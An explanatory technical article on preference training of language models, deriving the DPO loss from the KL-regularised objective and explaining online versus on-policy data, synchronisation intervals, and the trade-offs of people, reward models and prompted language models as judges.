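# Online DPO and the choice of prompts for fresh preference pairs

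## Background: how DPO and PPO learn from preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same request, where a judge has marked one answer in each pair as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard RLHF algorithm at the time was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the model writes answers during training, receives a score for each and shifts towards answers like those that scored well.

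The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online DPO, the current model writes new answers during training, and a judge compares them immediately. Someone must choose the prompts for these answers, and those prompts may differ from the ones the judge was trained on and from the ones users will later send. We need a little mathematics, shared by DPO and PPO, to see when these differences matter and why fresh answers might help.

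### A prompt and two responses

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and recommends rest over cramming. The user's message is the prompt, and each reply is a response. The model is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. It generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

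Preference training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the model should stay fairly close to it during later training.

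Suppose a person reads both replies to the panicking user and prefers the warm one. The two replies form a preference pair, with the warm reply as the chosen response and the blunt one as the rejected response. The person is the judge here, though a program can also be the judge. Because nobody can read every response a model writes during training, Ouyang and colleagues used such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

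Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The model therefore allows for disagreement, which is common in real data. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where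 $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. If the warm reply scores 3 and the blunt reply 2, adding ten points to both doesn't change the predicted preference. The rewards therefore have no fixed zero, and the zero can differ from one prompt to the next. Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The derivation of DPO depends on the zero being arbitrary for each prompt.

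### The objective that both methods share

Given a reward, what should the policy do with it? Simply maximising the score would be risky, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and because the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for the usual compromise, in which the policy seeks reward but pays for its distance from the reference policy:

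$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and responses sampled from the policy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio $\ell_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy would seldom give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. For PPO, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$ of 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 with larger reward models, which prior work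 suggested were harder to exploit.

For any single prompt this problem has an exact solution, a result older than DPO. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell_\pi(x,y) - r(x,y)/\beta\big]$. The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. These products do not add up to one across responses, so one divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to obtain a proper probability distribution:

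$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

We now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

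To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference policy gives the panicking user only two replies, the blunt one with probability 0.8 and the warm one with probability 0.2, and the warm reply's reward is one point higher. The optimal policy then gives the warm reply 40% of the time with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and 99.98% with $\beta=0.1$. A reply that has zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

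The formula for $\pi^*$ does not include the distribution of prompts. Each prompt has its own optimum, which depends on the rewards and reference probabilities for that prompt alone. The derivation assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses for each prompt, independently of the others. A neural network meets this assumption only approximately because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

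### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it by reading the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is optimal for a given reward, they solved for the reward under which a given policy is optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

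The troublesome term is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is therefore the same number for both, and subtraction removes it. (Two responses to different prompts would leave a remainder.) What is left is a probability of preference that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the observed choices, just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

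$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the policy in training, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. It replaces the score from a separate reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. In the example of the two replies, at $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy raises the warm reply's probability from 20% to 65% and lowers the blunt one's from 80% to 35%. The difference between their implicit rewards is exactly one point, the same as the difference between their original rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy,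 and every such family of rewards contains one member of the implicit form, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability.

### One pair, worked through

The warm and blunt replies can serve as a training pair, with $\beta=0.1$, the default in the DPO paper. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin (the difference between the two implicit rewards) is therefore zero too, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$.

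Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio of the chosen reply has risen to $+2$ and that of the rejected reply has fallen to $-3$. The warm reply is now about 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, and the blunt reply about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.474$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy's implicit rewards imply a 62% chance that a judge prefers the warm reply. At $\beta=0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios would give the same prediction. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the policy fit the labels while staying nearer to the reference.

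Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. In the example, this weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. It keeps shrinking as the margin widens, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

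Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would have produced the same margin and the same loss, but the policy would have become less likely to give the good answer. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, describes DPO runs in which the probabilities of both responses fall and that of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and the pair contains no information about whether those are good.

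### PPO and GRPO

PPO pursues the shared objective by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and Ouyang and colleagues used it on GPT-3. The training program draws a prompt, the current policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. At each token, the program also subtracts a penalty proportional to the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, which brings the KL term into the reward. A separate value model learns to predict how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The program estimates an advantage $A$ for each token by comparing the reward received with the value model's predictions; $A$ is positive if the outcome was better than predicted. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage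 less probable. PPO makes several passes over each batch to get more out of it, and uses clipping to restrain these updates, which could otherwise change the policy destructively. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's present probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, PPO maximises the average of $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big)$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. The updated policy then writes the next batch of responses.

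*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. The policy instead generates a group of responses to each prompt (64 in that paper's main run), and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

### Who writes the responses

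DPO needs a prompt, two texts and a label. Its loss has no term for where the texts came from, and a policy can compute the probability of any text, including one it would never have written. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that begins by sampling both responses from the reference policy, but they expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and did so themselves. Their dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from an unknown language model. Since they had no matching SFT model, they made a reference policy by fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses, which reduced the mismatch between the policy and the data. Later projects have deliberately moved further from the policy's own output. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, the chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the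 rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter version.

PPO trains the policy on responses it has just written, so it doesn't need a dataset of existing answers. The average in the shared objective is over the policy's own responses, and PPO estimates it by sampling them. Ouyang and colleagues ran their PPO stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the responses and their scores were generated during training. The DPO loss, by contrast, can be computed on pairs from any source and of any age.

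## What online and on-policy mean

DPO can use any such pair, so whoever runs it can choose where the responses come from and when the judge labels them. Data is on-policy if the responses come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from another model, a person or an older copy of the policy. It is online if the judge labels the responses during training, and offline if this happens before training starts.

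Many papers conflate "online" and "on-policy". In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) classify methods by how they acquire preference data during training, then say that real-time feedback keeps the learning on-policy. Feedback alone can't do that, since a judge can label a year-old answer from another model in real time.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) formally defines these terms in an appendix. Let $\pi_{\theta_t}$ be the policy after $t$ updates. Training on a pair is on-policy if both responses are samples from $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)$, and off-policy otherwise. It is online if the current policy generates the two responses and an available preference function (a person, a reward model or a language model) then picks the better one. It is offline if a policy $\rho$, possibly different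 from $\pi_{\theta_t}$, generated the responses before training.

Read literally, this makes every online pair on-policy. But Guo and colleagues note that online training can be off-policy, for instance when it mixes fresh and stored data. They distinguish the terms more clearly when describing their algorithm, where learning is on-policy because the responses are sampled from the current policy, and online because the judge is queried during training. Reinforcement learning researchers use the words in much the same way. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, "offline" and "online" usually separate learning from a fixed dataset from learning that continues to interact with its environment, while "off-policy" and "on-policy" concern where the responses come from. It is simplest to use "online" for when the responses are labeled and "on-policy"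 for which model wrote them. "Online DPO" then means DPO with fresh responses and fresh labels.

| | Labels from before training | Labels made during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Current policy writes both responses** | Pairs from the starting model, at the first update only | Online DPO; PPO, with scores in place of pairs |
| **Other responses** | Offline DPO on a public dataset | IPO-MD |

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduces IPO-MD, which uses a loss related to DPO's and samples responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. A preference model labels the responses during training, so the labels are fresh even though the responses don't come from the current policy alone.

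On-policy responses with old labels are almost a contradiction, because a response that did not exist until this moment cannot already have a label. The combination occurs at the very start of training, if the pairs came from the starting model. After one update the policy has changed, and the remaining pairs are off-policy. (A task with only a handful of possible answers is an exception, since a person could rank them all in advance.)

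### The online DPO loop

Guo and colleagues' algorithm is short. With a batch of one, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a prompt from a list.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy. Other versions of the loop sample more.
3. Have the judge compare or score the responses.
4. Form a pair from a better response and a worse one.
5. Take one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair, then start again with the updated policy.

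The sampling temperature affects whether responses are strictly on-policy. A temperature below 1 makes the policy's likely tokens even likelier, and a temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, sampled at a temperature of 1, so their responses came from the same distribution whose probabilities the loss uses. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9, which is, strictly speaking, a slightly different policy, though they count the result as on-policy.

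When a prompt has more than two responses, there must be a rule for choosing which two to pair. For ordinary user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the responses with the highest and lowest reward model scores. For mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, they drew the chosen response at random from the correct ones and the rejected response from the incorrect ones. They skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, since no pair was possible.

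Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses changes what the policy learns from. The better of two responses falls in the top 5% of the policy's output, by the judge's score, about 10% of the time, while the best of sixteen does 56% of the time. Such pairs are usually called on-policy because the policy wrote every candidate, but they don't look like two ordinary samples from it.

### What the gradient leaves out

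In online DPO, the policy's parameters, $\theta$, determine which responses the policy generates and also appear in the loss on those responses. Guo and colleagues point out that $\theta$ appears only in the loss in offline DPO and affects only the sampling in RLHF.

Write $c_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss on one pair. If the policy writes both responses and a separate judge labels them, the average loss is

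$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big],$$

where the judge decides which of $y_1$ and $y_2$ becomes $y_w$. The product rule gives its gradient two terms:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla c_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta\,\nabla\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla c_\theta]$ holds the pair fixed and improves the policy's ranking of it. The other term accounts for how changing $\theta$ also changes which pairs are sampled. Guo and colleagues drop it by stopping the gradient at sampling and at labelling, so the software treats the responses and labels as constants. The update is then the ordinary DPO update on a newly sampled pair.

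Part of the reason is practical. Tokens and labels are discrete choices, so the software cannot differentiate through them. It would have to estimate the sampling term from the losses of individual samples, as policy gradient methods do with rewards, and such estimates are noisy. PPO keeps a value model largely to reduce that noise. If the policy served as its own judge, $\theta$ would affect the labels directly and the full gradient would have a third term.

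A better reason to drop the sampling term is that it can push the policy in the wrong direction. In the example of the panicking user, the warm reply is worth a point more than the blunt one, and at $\beta=0.5$ the best policy gives the warm reply 65% of the time. Under that policy, a pair of identical replies has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. A pair with one reply of each kind has an average loss of 0.582, because the policy can partly predict the judge's choice. The sampling term therefore favours mixed pairs, which are most common when the policy gives each reply half the time, so it would push the warm reply's share down from 65% towards 50%. A policy can lower this loss by writing pairs that are easy to rank, whether or not its answers improve. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the stopped gradient averages zero at the best policy, because the predicted and actual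 preference probabilities agree for every pair.

Some researchers have kept the dependence anyway. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats online alignment as a bilevel problem, in which the solution to an inner optimisation generates the data for an outer one, and reduces it to a single objective. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) writes that objective as an average over responses from a distribution that depends on $\theta$. Ding and colleagues report higher win rates than DPO with models of up to 8 billion parameters. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) adds a KL penalty to the objective and gives the first convergence guarantees.

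Policy gradient methods such as PPO give a larger push to a response that scores far above expectation than to one that scores slightly above. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses. If the judge is a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response, a win by 7 points and a win by 0.1 produce the same label, and the size of the update depends on how the policy already ranks the pair. A judge that chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities would preserve some of the difference, since the better response would win 99.9% of the time in the first case and 52.5% in the second, but the policy would need many labels to learn it. Lanchantin and colleagues note that reducing the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to increase expected reward, but that the loss on a given pair can be calculated without noise.

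When the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has the same weight, and the DPO update has the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of $+1$ for winning the comparison and $-1$ for losing it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a form of online DPO in which the current policy becomes the reference at every iteration, so this holds each time. However, margins then never accumulate, the weight never shrinks, and the loss no longer keeps the policy close to the model it started from. With a fixed reference policy, the updates differ from a policy gradient as soon as training moves the margins.

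### Initial and gradual response shift

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways a dataset's responses can differ from the policy's. An initial shift exists before the first update if another model $\rho\neq\pi_{\theta_0}$ generated the data. A gradual shift develops as training moves $\pi_{\theta_t}$ away from $\pi_{\theta_0}$.

To check for an initial shift, they used GPT-2 Large as the policy and compared the log-probabilities it gave to its own responses and to responses from PaLM 2-S, a later Google model. The PaLM responses got clearly lower log-probabilities. A developer can reduce this shift by first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Sampling every pair from the starting model removes the initial shift.

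Neither remedy prevents the gradual shift that results from successful training. In the two-reply example, about 80% of the responses in a dataset sampled from the starting policy will be blunt, but at $\beta=0.1$ the best policy gives the blunt reply only about 0.02% of the time. Late in training, most of the dataset would therefore concern a reply that the policy almost never gives. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the shift, but only by limiting how much the policy can improve. The alternative is to sample new responses from the current policy.

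### How often to refresh the responses

Online DPO samples new responses after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues treat this as one end of a scale. In their set-up, one group of processors trains the policy while another runs a copy of it, the generator, to produce the responses. The generator receives the policy's current weights after every $s$ updates, so setting $s=1$ gives online DPO. With $s=\infty$, the generator is synchronised only before training, which gives offline DPO on the starting model's own responses. Intermediate values of $s$ give semi-online DPO, for which they tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

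At a synchronization interval of $s$ updates, the generator is on average $(s-1)/2$ updates behind the policy, or 4.5 updates when $s=10$. This lag does not directly indicate how much the responses have shifted, because a high learning rate can move the policy further in ten updates than a low one does in a hundred. Larger intervals let the generator answer many prompts in parallel without waiting for the trainer. Lanchantin and colleagues found that moderate intervals reduced performance only slightly.

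The generator, which produces the responses, is separate from the reference policy, which supplies the denominators in the DPO loss. Either can be updated without the other. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in some configurations and updated it along with the generator in others. PPO can also use slightly old responses, but its probability ratio corrects for their age, within the limits of clipping, whereas the DPO loss has no such correction.

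Iterative DPO goes much longer between batches of new responses. It trains on a whole dataset, has the resulting model write new responses, and repeats. 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a commercial example, which began with an offline stage using responses that the company's supervised fine-tuned model had written at several temperatures. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair if the gap was large enough. Two rounds of what the report calls online DPO followed. In each, the latest model wrote 16 candidate responses per prompt, and the same reward model scored them to form a pair. Because the data stayed fixed within a round, 01.AI could compute the reference policy's log-probabilities beforehand and leave that model out of memory during training.

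On Lanchantin and colleagues' scale, two rounds are much closer to offline than to online DPO. By the definition in Guo and colleagues' appendix, only the first update of each round was on-policy. Yet Guo and colleagues list iterative DPO as both on-policy and online in their comparison of methods. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, conceding in a footnote that methods like theirs are "only partially online". Their algorithm samples a batch from the current policy, fits the DPO loss to it fully and then samples the next. The disagreement is over whether to judge by the batch or by the update, since a batch can be on-policy when the model generates it but off-policy for most of the updates that use it.

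*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same compromise outside language, applying semi-online DPO to a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein structure. The model generates a batch of sequences, several programs predict their properties, and the model trains for several steps on the resulting pairs before generating the next batch. The sampling temperature is set higher than in evaluation to make the sequences more varied, so the pairs differ from the policy's normal output even before the first training step.

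### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a developer takes a dataset of old responses and has a better judge label them again during training. Under Guo and colleagues' formal definition, this would be offline because the responses predate training, even though the labels are new. It is clearer to separate who wrote the responses from when they were labeled, and to say that the data are off-policy and the labels are online. New labels can correct old mistakes or reflect a change in what the developer wants, but they provide no information about responses the policy has since learned to write. Liu and colleagues' OPTUNE reuses only some responses, keeping those with high rewards and regenerating those with low ones. The kept responses become off-policy as the policy changes, even if that policy originally wrote them.

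Fresh responses scored by an old reward model count as both online and on-policy. Yi-Lightning's online rounds used a reward model that 01.AI had trained on public preference data and on human judgments of responses from its earlier fine-tuned checkpoints. The latest model might no longer give those responses. Guo and colleagues make the same point about RLHF in general, where the reward model usually learns from one policy's responses and then scores another's. "Online" describes when the responses are labeled, not when the reward model was trained. Using fresh responses can therefore remove response shift from the policy's data, while the reward model may still score responses unlike those it was trained on.

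SPIN, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, pairs a human-written answer with one from the model's previous iteration and always labels the human answer as chosen. These pairs are off-policy, and would be even if the current policy wrote the rejected answer, because on-policy training requires the policy to write both responses. The labels are also effectively offline, because a rule fixes the winner before the model writes its answer and nobody compares the two. If the model eventually writes a better answer than the human one, the label will be wrong and nothing in the procedure will correct it.

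### Where the prompt comes from

These definitions all take the prompt $x$ as given, as the conditioning in $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)$ shows. A pair is on-policy if the current policy wrote both responses to $x$, and its labels are online if the judge made them during training, whatever $x$ is and whoever supplied it. A developer could therefore train a model only on requests to summarise news articles and then release it to people who are anxious about giving presentations. Every training pair could be fresh, but none would cover the requests these users send.

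Zhao and colleagues describe text generation as a sequence of states. Each state consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, and each new token leads to the next state. In on-policy sampling, the policy generates the tokens that lead to every state after the first. The first state is the prompt, which comes from a separate distribution that the policy does not control.

The prompt in a conversation can include text that the policy would never have written. If $x$ contains three earlier replies from another assistant, a fourth reply freshly sampled from the policy still counts as on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this complication in their experiments on user requests by using only the opening messages of conversations.

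Guo and colleagues took their generation prompts from the same preference datasets that supplied the pairs for offline DPO, and they assumed the evaluation prompts would be of the same kind. They list prompt distribution shift among the problems their method does not solve.

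## Where the fresh labels come from

Once the policy has written two answers to a prompt, a judge has to choose between them, and online DPO requires many such choices, made quickly. Guo and colleagues saw a model's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 training steps, or about 256,000 labelled pairs at their batch size of 128. They thought paying people to label that many pairs during training would be prohibitively expensive, so they used a language model instead.

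| Judge | Cost | Keeps up with a changing policy? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Highest per label, and slow | Yes, if they read the new answers | Disagreement; a taste for long answers |
| Fixed reward model | Preference data once, then very little | No | High scores for exaggerated versions of what people once liked |
| Retrained reward model | Some new labels throughout training | Yes, with a lag between updates | Mistakes on answers that the latest labels don't cover |
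| Prompted language model | One or two calls to a large model per pair | Partly; it needs no old preference data, but its weights are fixed | Sensitivity to order and length; gullibility |
| The policy itself | No second model | It changes with the policy, for better or worse | The same blind spots as the answers |
| Checker of correct answers | Very little, once someone has supplied the answers | Yes | Blindness to everything except correctness |

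### New labels from an old judgement

Suppose a reward model learned from comparisons like the one between the warm and blunt replies to the panicking user. The more sympathetic reply usually won, so the reward model gives sympathy a high score. Online DPO then makes the policy more sympathetic, until it answers with four paragraphs of reassurance and no advice. A person would now prefer the less effusive of two such replies. The reward model has never seen a comparison of this kind, so its brand-new label still favours the more effusive one. (Unfamiliar prompts can mislead a judge in the same way.)

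In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured this decline on tasks where a program could calculate the true reward. In one task, the policy earned a point for each of 30 common words it included in a short text. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, froze it and used it to label fresh pairs for DPO. On most tasks, its labels agreed with the true reward less often as the policy changed. At some points its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

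With the DPO loss, the less accurate the labels are, the less the policy learns to favour the better response. Suppose a judge picks the better response in a pair with probability $a$, and let $m$ be the margin by which the policy's implicit rewards favour that response. Averaged over the judge's choices, the gradient pushes $m$ up in proportion to $a-\sigma(m)$, so $m$ settles where $\sigma(m)=a$. This margin is about 0.85 if the judge is right 70% of the time. It is zero if the judge guesses, so the two responses end up with the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

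Random labeling errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. An outdated reward model is more harmful because it errs in the same direction on every pair of the same type, and the policy learns those errors as strongly as it would learn correct preferences.

Labels from a frozen reward model can be better than no fresh labels. Singhal and colleagues gave the same 50,000 comparisons to offline DPO and to online DPO with a frozen reward model, and the online version scored higher on all four of their synthetic tasks. When the reward was the number of different nouns in a short text, online DPO scored 33.2 and offline DPO scored 12. The scores were much closer on the task with 30 common words, at 7.8 and 6.9. Presumably the reward model gave useful labels early on, before the policy had changed much.

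Fixed reward models remain common because they are convenient. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* used one public reward model, from the Skywork series, to label every round of its online DPO experiments. It also tested the trained models on standard benchmarks to check whether general ability fell as the reward rose.

### Retraining the reward model

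The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and update the reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes developers doing this in rounds and names Claude and the Llama series as examples. After each round, people label new pairs from the improved policy, and the developers retrain the reward model. The reward model still becomes outdated as the policy changes within a round, but the new labels update it at the start of the next.

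D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO) updates the reward model more often and aims to use few expensive labels. It uses gold labels from people or another trusted judge, and silver labels from the reward model. Most of the time, it runs online DPO on silver labels. At regular intervals, it selects recent pairs, usually those whose two scores are closest, and requests gold labels for them. Both the reward model and the policy then train on these. The reward model never trains on silver labels, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes.

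Singhal and colleagues started the synthetic tasks with 1,600 comparisons and added between 1,000 and 4,000 gold labels during training. The updated reward model's accuracy stayed well above chance and sometimes improved, although the model was trained on far fewer comparisons than the frozen one. On one word task, D2PO needed about 100 new gold labels to reach the same reward as online DPO trained on 300 gold labels alone. On arithmetic, the reduction in labels was less clear.

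They also ran D2PO on ordinary chat requests, using 500 gold labels from GPT-4 that cost $60 per run, or 12 cents a label. D2PO earned more reward than the alternatives within that budget, but the models' scores on AlpacaEval, a public chat benchmark, followed no consistent pattern. At 12 cents a label, the 256,000 pairs in Guo and colleagues' estimate would have cost about $31,000, which explains the interest in a cheap judge that needs only occasional correction.

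DPO could use the gold labels directly, but Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs fewer examples to learn to recognise a good answer than to learn to write one, which would be a reason to train a reward model on the labels first. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They updated a reward model after every batch of 64 prompts and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model against it, using a policy gradient method instead of DPO. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best version matched an offline pipeline that had used 200,000 choices between the starting model's responses. The versions without a reward model did better than the offline pipeline but fell well short of the online one that used a reward model.

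The tenfold saving comes from the best version, which combined retraining with selecting the pairs its reward model was most uncertain about. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Real raters may be harder to learn from, since they tire and have different preferences.

### A prompted language model: Guo and colleagues' experiments

A language model can follow written instructions to judge which of two answers is better, without first training on preference pairs for the task. Guo and colleagues built online DPO around such a judge in early 2024. The models they used are now several generations old, but the study is still the standard reference for the method. Its control experiments are more informative than its main results.

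Guo and colleagues used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The policy was the smallest, PaLM 2-XS, after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the largest, PaLM 2-L. They trained separate policies for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The judge gave each of the two answers a probability of being the better one. Language models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The judge agreed with human preferences on 73% of summary pairs and about 70% of pairs in the other two tasks, roughly as often as the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another.

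Human raters then compared online DPO with offline DPO and scored each answer from 1 to 5:

| Task | Preferred online DPO | Preferred offline DPO | Tie | Mean score, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 7.69% | 28.57% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 20.20% | 21.20% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 3.84% | 35.90% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. But Guo and colleagues chose the best version of each for the human comparison, so overtraining alone does not explain why offline DPO lost. Online training also helped two related methods, IPO and SLiC. On TL;DR, raters preferred the online version of IPO to the offline one by 64.81% to 3.71%, and the online version of SLiC by 71.43% to 1.59%.

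Raters also compared four systems on TL;DR and picked online DPO 58% of the time. None of the others got more than 7%, and 26% of the comparisons were ties. The others were offline DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model labels a dataset, a reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the reward model. (The paper's introduction lists the fine-tuned starting model in place of offline DPO.)

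In these comparisons, offline DPO trained on old responses with human labels, while online DPO trained on fresh responses with labels from PaLM 2-L. Online DPO's advantage could therefore come from the fresh responses, the source of the labels, or both.

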